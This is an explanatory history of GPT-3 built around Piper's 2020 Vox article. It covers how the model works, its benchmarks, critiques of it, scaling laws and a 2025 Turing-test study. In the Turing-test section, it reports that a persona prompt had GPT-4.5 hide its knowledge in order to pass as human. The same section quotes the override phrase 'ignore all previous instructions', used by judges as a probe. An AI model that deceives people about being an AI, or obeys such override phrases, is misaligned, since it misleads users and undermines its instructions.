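# Kelsey Piper's 2020 Vox explainer on GPT-3

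## The article and how GPT-3 works

*GPT-3, explained: This new language AI is uncanny, funny — and a big deal* is an August 2020 article by the American journalist Kelsey Piper for the news site Vox. It explains GPT-3, a program from the AI research lab OpenAI that continues whatever text a user types into it. GPT-3 is a language model, which means it is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Piper wrote for general readers, few of whom could have tried GPT-3 because OpenAI was still choosing who got access.

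Piper was then a staff writer for Future Perfect, a Vox section that covers world problems from the standpoint of effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. She founded the student effective altruism group at Stanford, where she earned a degree in symbolic systems in 2016, and ran the writing team at the start-up Triplebyte before joining Vox. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, so Piper was already interested in where AI was heading when she wrote about GPT-3.

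Piper gives her verdict in the opening paragraphs. She had tested the previous model, GPT-2, a year earlier and had now spent days with its successor. "The hype is real," she concluded, though she granted that the program had shortcomings. Her view was closer to that of the economist Tyler Cowen than to that of OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman. In July Cowen had called GPT-3 a "contender for the most spectacularly newsworthy happening of 2020", a line quoted in Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020). Altman thought the hype was "way too much" and pointed to serious weaknesses and silly mistakes, in remarks that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted.

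Piper could compare GPT-3 with GPT-2, which she had seen demonstrated at OpenAI in February 2019. She wrote about the demonstration in Vox's *An AI helped us write this article* (2019), for which she gave the program one sentence to continue. She found the prose rough, with the occasional non-sequitur, and less coherent the longer it ran. GPT-2 made up all the quotations and statistics in its news stories. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, citing the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (latkes, 2019), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes OpenAI's announcement.

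The opening of Piper's August 2020 article misdates the announcement of GPT-3 to "last month", meaning July. OpenAI's researchers had described the model in May, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave its design and test results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The Next Web (2020) was covering the paper by 29 May. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) launched a commercial interface, or API, through which other companies' software could send text to the model and get a continuation back. Access was free for two months but open only to "qualified" customers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. In July OpenAI widened the private test. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* describes OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants that month, and their experiments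 filled social media. By 22 September, when OpenAI (2020) announced a licence for Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the interface.

OpenAI did not publish the model for anyone to download and run. *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities* quotes the company's stated reason, which was that nobody could easily predict what people would do with the model. If harmful uses appeared, OpenAI could adjust access to an interface but not to a published model.

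The article also calls OpenAI "Elon Musk-founded". Musk was one of several founders, including Altman, and he left the board in 2018, two years before GPT-3. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) dates OpenAI to 2015 and names Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among its early investors.

### From prompt to text

GPT-3 produces all its output by repeating one operation. It takes some text and predicts what comes next, as Kevin Lacker, an early tester, explained in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*.

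The prompt is the text the user supplies. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To build the list of possible tokens, engineers start with single characters (strictly, bytes), find the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, merge it into one unit, and repeat. After about 50,000 rounds, most common words have their own token, while a rare surname may need three or four. *Why GPT-3 Matters* points out that GPT-3 uses the same token scheme as GPT-2. Piper's 2019 description of GPT-2 as choosing words one at a time was therefore a fair simplification.

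Next, the model turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 layers of arithmetic. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The second transforms each list separately. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

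Take the prompt "The ferry leaves at". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Possible next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| noon | 0.35 |
| six | 0.25 |
| dawn | 0.15 |
| the | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 |

The software picks one token at random, in proportion to these figures. Suppose it draws "six". The text becomes "The ferry leaves at six", and the software repeats the calculation on the longer text, adding one token each time. Next, "in" might get 0.30, then "the" 0.95, then "morning" 0.60. The probability of "six in the morning" is the product of the steps, 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 4 per cent. Another run from the same prompt could easily produce "noon" instead.

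Users could adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the odds of "noon" over "six" rise from 1.4:1 to nearly 2:1. Close to zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which tends to produce flat, repetitive prose. Arram Sabeti's *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) lists a temperature of "75" for its short stories, presumably meaning 0.75.

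No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. If "noon" is the most likely word after "The ferry leaves at", the model will often produce it, whether or not any ferry leaves at noon. This is also why GPT-2 invented the quotations that Piper noticed in its news stories. News stories usually include quotations, so a likely continuation includes them too.

### Where the probabilities come from

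The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The term caused some confusion at the time. Mira Murati, then an executive at OpenAI, clearly explained repeated next-word prediction in the journal Daedalus, but mistakenly wrote that the blanks the system fills in "are known as parameters" (Murati 2022). The blank is the missing next token, and the parameters determine which tokens are likely to fill it.

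Training begins with nearly random parameters. The training software takes a passage of real text, has the model assign probabilities to each next token, and checks the probability it gave to the actual token in the passage. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the passage reads "The ferry leaves at dawn" and the model gave "dawn" 0.15, the loss on that token is 1.90. The software then works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Afterwards "dawn" might get 0.16, for a loss of 1.83. GPT-3's training processed about 3.2 million tokens per adjustment and 300 billion in all, or roughly 100,000 adjustments.

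In 2019 Piper called GPT-2 "unsupervised" and explained that it had learned from reading 8 million internet articles, without explicit training for the tasks on which OpenAI tested it. Brown and colleagues use the term in the same sense for GPT-3. In supervised learning, people label the examples, such as by marking a review as positive or an email as spam. Nobody labelled GPT-3's training text. The term can still mislead, because every step of training does have a right answer, which is the next token in the passage. Many researchers now prefer "self-supervised" for this reason. The difference matters in practice because of cost, since labelling requires paid workers, while the web has a great many pages of writing that already contain their own answers.

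### Size and data

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues describe it as ten times larger than any earlier "non-sparse" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every prediction. The largest of those was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. The Next Web's early report mistakenly gave the increase over GPT-2 as tenfold.

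The total follows almost entirely from the network's dimensions. In each layer, attention uses four square grids of 12,288 by 12,288 numbers, and the second part of the layer uses the equivalent of eight more. That makes about 1.8 billion numbers per layer, or about 174 billion across all 96 layers. Most of the remaining numbers store the starting list for each token.

GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, except for a change to the attention pattern in some layers that reduces computation. When GPT-2 came out, a commenter in the thread that latkes started found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea", only a fairly simple network with a huge dataset and a large budget. The same could be said of GPT-3, which has a larger network, dataset and budget. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to measure the effect of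 size alone.

The training text came from five collections.

| Collection | Share of training | Passes through the collection | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages from collected web links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
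| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of the web, and much of it is junk. The researchers began with 45 terabytes, kept the pages that most resembled a set of good-quality reference texts, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They still trusted it less than the other training data, so they trained the model on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, deliberately accepting a little memorisation in return for better text.

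GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 English words, and the prompt and the continuation shared that space. Any text before those tokens had no effect on the next token. A user who wanted a long story had to drop the beginning to make room for the end.

### Prompts in place of retraining

A program that only continues text can still do other jobs if the prompt makes the job look like a text to continue. Suppose someone wants to sort customer comments:

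```
The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. -> negative
We stayed until closing and booked again for Friday. -> positive
My phone died twice before lunch. -> negative
The seats were soft and the film flew by. ->
```

The most likely next token is "positive", so the model gives that as its answer. Putting worked examples in the prompt like this is called few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window. They also tested the model with a single example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot). The model's parameters stay the same in all three cases, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. OpenAI advertised its interface by telling customers that they could "program" it with examples.

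The usual method in 2020 was fine-tuning. To sort comments, an engineer would collect thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and continue training the model until its parameters suited the task. The resulting model was specific to sorting comments, so building a translation tool meant starting again with another dataset. Subbiah, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, lists another drawback in the slides *GPT-3*, which is that fine-tuned models are more likely to exploit spurious correlations. For instance, if most comments that mention a waiter are complaints, the model may treat "waiter" as a sign of displeasure, and score well on test comments from the same source but fail elsewhere.

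Brown and colleagues acknowledge that before GPT-3, few-shot results had been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. They hypothesized that a larger model would narrow the gap, and left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work.

Prompts also affect quality, because GPT-3 continues each kind of document the way such documents usually go. Sabeti asked it for stories under different labels and found that those labelled as coming from fanfiction.net had more spelling and grammar mistakes than those labelled "award winning". Early users who got a poor answer therefore could not be sure whether the model was incapable of a better one or whether their prompt had suggested the wrong kind of document.

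Brown and colleagues call the use of examples in a prompt "in-context learning", but they leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The comment-sorting prompt cannot settle this because the web is full of reviews with ratings. Tasks unlikely to appear in the training text are better evidence, so the researchers made up several, such as using an invented word in a sentence after a single definition.

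## How good GPT-3 was: demonstrations, tests and failures

Few people could use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, so most formed their opinion of it from samples that testers posted online. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, generated a large collection of literary samples. WIRED's *Did a Person Write This Headline?* describes Branwen's versions of Harry Potter in the styles of Ernest Hemingway and Jane Austen. In the Austen version, it is universally acknowledged that "a broken Harry is in want of a book". Arram Sabeti's first post, *GPT-3: An AI that’s eerily good at writing almost anything*, includes a story in the style of Raymond Chandler. Potter is a private eye in a ratty tweed suit who walks up to a young man in the street and punches him in the jaw. The artist Mario Klingemann gave GPT-3 only a title ("The importance of being on Twitter"), the name Jerome K. Jerome and the word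 "It", and got back a passable Jerome story about Londoners twittering like starlings.

Samples like these show that GPT-3 could produce such text, but not how often it did. If one output in five is good, a tester who generates five and posts the best will have a good one 67 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent of the time with ten tries. Sabeti disclosed that about two-thirds of the examples in that first post were the best of a few attempts.

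In a later post, Sabeti published the first five stories GPT-3 produced from each of four prompts, without selecting the best. Getting those 20 stories took 24 attempts, because four produced something else, such as a summary or a copyright notice. Most of the stories are coherent, though none is much longer than a paragraph. Fiction also suits a program that has no way to check whether what it writes is true. Sabeti found comedy the easiest thing to get from GPT-3, and thought this was because audiences forgive any lapse in logic or continuity if the joke works.

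### Benchmark scores

Standard tests measure how often a model gets things right. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on a wide range of them and wrote some of their own. To test arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds, put worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Problem | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
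| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4×8) | 21.3% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised sums from the web, the researchers searched its training text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to account for its scores. Many of its wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall. But a model with a reliable method of column addition would not lose so much accuracy between three-digit and four-digit problems. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions.

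GPT-3's results on other researchers' tests were just as uneven. The table compares GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, with the best earlier system on each test. Most of those systems had the advantage of fine-tuning.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
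| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| HellaSwag | The best ending to a story or set of instructions | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed facts found in Wikipedia | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | Answers to high-school reading questions | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive of these. The earlier record-holder could search 21 million documents for each answer, while GPT-3 relied only on its parameters. On Natural Questions, which asks for more obscure facts, the system that searched documents scored much higher than GPT-3.

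SuperGLUE offers the best comparison between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 narrowly beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an earlier language model that scored 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned system. So by mid-2020 a user with a few dozen examples and no engineering skill could roughly match results that had recently required a large labelled dataset, but anyone who needed the highest accuracy still had to fine-tune.

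The SuperGLUE average combines widely differing scores. On COPA, where the task is to identify the cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0 against a record of 94.8. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4, and guessing would score 50. The researchers tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt and none worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. ANLI also tests this skill. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using examples chosen to defeat language models. The smaller models did no better than guessing on ANLI, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the record in the hardest round.

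Some of these scores may be slightly too high. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They marked the PIQA result as doubtful for this reason. They also found a significant minority of LAMBADA in the training text, though their analysis suggested it made a negligible difference.

### News stories

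Brown and colleagues also measured how well people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. The prompt included three real news articles, because without them GPT-3 often treated the opening as a tweet and continued with replies. Software chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

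Participants judging whether GPT-3's articles were machine-written were right 52 per cent of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A second group got 86 per cent on articles from a deliberately bad model, so people could spot machine text when it was poor enough. Accuracy was 76 per cent for the smallest model in the GPT-3 family. For GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters stories, it was again 52 per cent.

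This is strong evidence of fluency, but much weaker evidence of accuracy. The generated article that fooled the most people, which only 12 per cent judged correctly, was about a split in the United Methodist Church. It states that an earlier split in 1968 created the Evangelical United Brethren Church, when that church actually merged with the Methodists that year to form the denomination. A reader who knew or looked up the history would have caught the mistake, but participants only had to judge who had written the article.

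### Nonsense questions

Kevin Lacker, an early tester, put questions to GPT-3 and recorded its answers in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* in July 2020. He used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on ordinary knowledge, correctly answering that a giraffe has two eyes, that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio, and that Lasker was the chess champion Capablanca beat. Lacker then tried comparisons too mundane for anyone to have written down, and GPT-3 got four out of five right. Its one wrong answer was that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

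GPT-3 did much worse when the question had no sensible answer. It answered that a foot has two eyes, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. It also made mistakes on tasks with several steps. GPT-3 wrote a correct line of Ruby code to reverse a list, but when Lacker gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order.

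Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt had caused the problem. All five of Lacker's examples paired a sensible question with a confident answer, so another confident answer was the natural way to continue. Cammarata added a line explaining that the AI answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples. GPT-3 then rejected the nonsense question about bonks and a quoit.

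Sabeti tested this fix more thoroughly, with a longer prompt and the temperature at zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The exception was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people also get wrong. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it rejected were unanswerable, such as a request for Larry Page's email password.

Those totals somewhat overstate GPT-3's performance. At first GPT-3 dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the second attempt as a success. The totals also leave out eight sensible questions that Sabeti wrote to resemble the nonsense in the prompt. For example, the prompt had asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 rejected the question of where people learn to play it.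 It accepted only two of the eight. GPT-3 had learned a real distinction between sense and nonsense from a handful of examples, but it also relied on superficial resemblance to them.

Sabeti argued that a tester can prove that GPT-3 is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. This is a fair objection to treating Lacker's results as the limit of GPT-3's ability. Lacker had made the same point in the original post, describing them as what GPT-3 does "out of the box". The results are still a good guide to what an ordinary user would have got.

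### Marcus and Davis

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), the best-known attack on GPT-3, came out on 22 August. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was a longstanding critic of this kind of AI, and Ernest Davis was a computer scientist there. The article presented six short stories that GPT-3 had finished badly. In the first, someone absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In GPT-3's endings to two others, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained goes to court in a bathing suit, and the host of a dinner party saws a door in half to get a table through the doorway.

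Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go together but nothing about the world. OpenAI had not given them access despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them.

Marcus and Davis put all 157 of their tests online. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, they explain that they designed the prompts to be hard. They then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out any that got a sensible response, without keeping a record of those. They graded 71 results as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but they call these totals "essentially meaningless".

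The six published failures, like Sabeti's best stories, therefore show what GPT-3 could do but not how often it would do it. The testers ran most prompts both at temperature zero and at a more random setting, and at least two of the six had a good ending at the other setting, including one in which GPT-3 took the table apart. Some of the grading was also harsh. A story about a restaurant that forgot the spoon counted as a failure because the diner asked a neighbour to share one.

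Marcus and Davis's full list contains better evidence for their case than the article does. They ran the cranberry juice story with four different additions. At temperature zero, bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant each put the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis graded all three answers as successes. With grape juice, the drinker died. Since GPT-3 predicted harm whatever was added, its three correct answers may reflect no more knowledge of poisons than the wrong one. In one run it added the moral that you should know what a drink is before you drink it. GPT-3 seems to have been completing a cautionary tale, which was a reasonable way to continue the text even though it produced the wrong answer about grape juice.

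Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that a better prompt would fix this, and had found one themselves. When they presented the story as a multiple-choice question about whether the mixture was dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a decisive objection to relying on GPT-3, since a user who already knows the right answer doesn't need the program. But it doesn't support the larger claim in their subtitle, that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". The arithmetic scores, or the 14 nonsense questions out of 15, would be hard to explain if GPT-3 had no relevant knowledge at all.

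Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander ran the six prompts on an improved version of GPT-3 and got four right answers, one questionable and one wrong. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) correctly objected that retesting only the failures can show improvement but not decline. They reran the whole set, reduced to 80 prompts by dropping duplicates and using one setting, and successes rose from 45 to 50 per cent. They found the new mistakes subtler and less bizarre, but GPT-3 now failed a sum about frogs on a log that it had got right in 2020. The small overall gain is hard to interpret because Davis and Marcus had already said that the 2020 totals should not be treated as a measure of anything.

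Other critics kept finding mistakes by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how Gary Smith asked the model everyday questions, including one about walking downstairs, and easily recognized that the answers did not come from a person.

### The verdicts of 2020

Piper's view of GPT-3 was closer to Sam Altman's than her line "The hype is real" and his "The GPT-3 hype is way too much" suggest. She allowed that GPT-3 had shortcomings, and he called it impressive. Altman also expected AI to change the world, and described GPT-3 as "just a very early glimpse" of that.

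MIT Technology Review likewise called GPT-3 "a huge leap forward" in an article titled *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The article calls the model mindless, citing its "ridiculous howlers" and successes that read like cut-and-paste jobs. GPT-3 did make such errors, but cut-and-paste is a poor description of a program that could add three-digit numbers whose sums were almost never in its training text.

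Piper and people who were much less excited about GPT-3 broadly agreed on how much it improved on GPT-2, and the evidence supports them. A year earlier, GPT-2's stories had become less coherent as they got longer, but now readers could not tell GPT-3's 500-word articles from real ones. The disagreement was over what that fluency meant. The test scores could not settle it, because GPT-3 did very well on some tasks that seem to need understanding and failed others that a child could do.

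### The Turing test

The subtitle of *GPT-3, explained* is more specific: "Computers are getting closer to passing the Turing Test." The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine could be called intelligent. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is the person.

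None of the evidence from 2020 described so far comes from such a test. The readers of GPT-3's news stories could not question the writer, and Lacker knew all along that the answers came from a machine. The subtitle was still a reasonable and modest inference. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise judged in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* that GPT-3 seemed closer to passing than any earlier system, but added that "closer" does not mean "close".

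Language models took about five more years to pass the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In each of the 1,023 games, a judge chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system, side by side on a split screen, and then chose which was human. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

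The table gives how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt told the model to write as a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, keeps most replies under five words and doesn't know much about the world. With it, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four, which is a clear pass. Llama's result is weaker than it looks, because Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. With only 108 student games, a true rate of 40 per cent could easily have produced the 45 per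 cent they observed.

Earlier models had done much worse in three-way tests, where judges identified them more than 90 per cent of the time. In an easier version, where the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, Jones and Bergen had found that people took GPT-4 for human in 54 per cent of conversations.

It is doubtful that passing the test shows intelligence, although Turing suggested it would. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, whereas 61 per cent included small talk. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because it was rude and they expected an AI to be polite. The winning prompt told GPT-4.5 to hide how much it knew, and not knowing something an AI should know was one of the better signs that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness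 more than intelligence, but they argue that tricks of style can't explain the whole result, since a machine wins only by seeming more human than the real person it is compared with.

But that person had little time to make an impression. The median game contained eight messages, and the judges were laypeople with no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert judges and incentives next. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how each partner would react, or typed an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either, although Lacker had recommended nonsense questions to Turing test judges in 2020.

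## The argument from scale and what happened next

The title of Piper's article calls GPT-3 "a big deal", and much of the case for that rests on how OpenAI made it. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's, with a bigger model, more varied data and longer training. David Chalmers, in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, likewise saw no major new technology in GPT-3, yet thought it important. As an argument, the case goes like this:

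1. GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2.
2. GPT-3 is much more capable.
3. So the extra size, data and compute produced most of the improvement.
4. Researchers can afford much more of all three, and nothing yet shows that adding them has stopped working.
5. So larger models of the same kind will probably be more capable still.

The smaller models in the GPT-3 family support step 3, because OpenAI trained them on the same mix of text and scores on most tests rose with size. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said that in about 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked good algorithms. After the GPT-3 paper, he said, he would have known exactly what to do with one.

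Step 5 is an extrapolation, and two models are a poor basis for extrapolating. The main support for this step came from measurements that OpenAI had published four months before the GPT-3 paper.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many networks of the same general type as GPT-2, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in both model size and dataset size, meaning that it was proportional to each raised to a small negative power, as long as the other wasn't limiting performance.

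| Resource | Exponent | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | Loss falls 5% |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | Loss falls 6% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | −0.050 | Loss falls 3% |

The shape of the network hardly affected its performance. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Improvements also carried over to other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, although the loss on these was higher by a roughly constant amount.

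Researchers measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations. This is close to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days listed in Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first written in 2020.

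Brown and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3 family, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it gives a loss of 1.73. Each loss corresponds to the probability the model typically gave to the actual next token.

| Compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% |
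| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 | 29% |

GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so it was a real test of whether loss would keep following a power law, and it did. But by this formula, halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives a similar figure from Kaplan and colleagues' graph, where going from a loss of 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

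Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. They also found that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Their method for allocating compute increases data slowly, so with enough compute, the loss predicted from compute falls below the loss predicted from data. They estimated, very roughly, that this would happen at 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7. GPT-3 was already close to that point, so in 2020 the lower rows of the table were much less certain than the first.

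### Why loss does not predict abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what the next model could do, because abilities that matter a great deal to users can have almost no effect on the average loss. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the mistake, but it is one letter in a long sentence. A model that always gets such pronouns right has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than a model that guesses them.

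Scoring can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. As a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its score on whole answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) cites Wei and colleagues (2022) on "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. This is a good point about what happens inside the model, but someone who needs a correct sum still sees a jump.

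*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to predict the abilities of later models from their loss. It plotted GPT-3's test scores against its loss, then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to predict the loss of later models. This is more careful than extrapolating from model size, because OpenAI had trained the small models on far more text than was efficient for them. The method still assumes that scores will keep following the same curve as the loss falls, which scores on skills like arithmetic had not done.

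### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen took the argument from scale further than most. Branwen defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the idea that once researchers find a design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay attributes a weaker version to the Google-owned lab DeepMind, saying the lab expected to have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it up.

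The strong version of the argument needs a reason why predicting text should lead to intelligence. Branwen's reason is that a model exhausts the easy patterns first, so it can only keep improving by learning harder ones. Before any learning, a program needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences a model generates start to make sense. People reach about 0.7, and the remaining gap between them and a good model is in whatever takes understanding to predict, such as the next step of an argument. Memorising should also stop being enough. A network can store thousands of sums more easily than it can learn addition, but it can't store every sum on the web, so learning addition eventually gives better predictions.

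Branwen had long doubted this reasoning, though it was hard to fault. Scaling might have required more text than exists, or models too large to build. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it showed progress at a price companies could pay. But the essay says "I don't know" about what a model with a still lower loss could do, and adds that nobody else seems to know either.

The essay also overstates how far the loss had fallen. It claims that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats, the units of natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction helps Branwen's case, because another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 28 per cent, about as much as it fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

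### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), a machine-learning practitioner and keen user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and argued that everyone already knew bigger was better, since other groups had built models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from the examples in its prompts. Its SuperGLUE score rose with the first example and then stayed almost flat. For arithmetic, the researchers supplied 50 worked sums, though nobody who can add needs 50 examples to recognise addition. The most remarkable test was the one with invented words, and the paper reported only six attempts at it.

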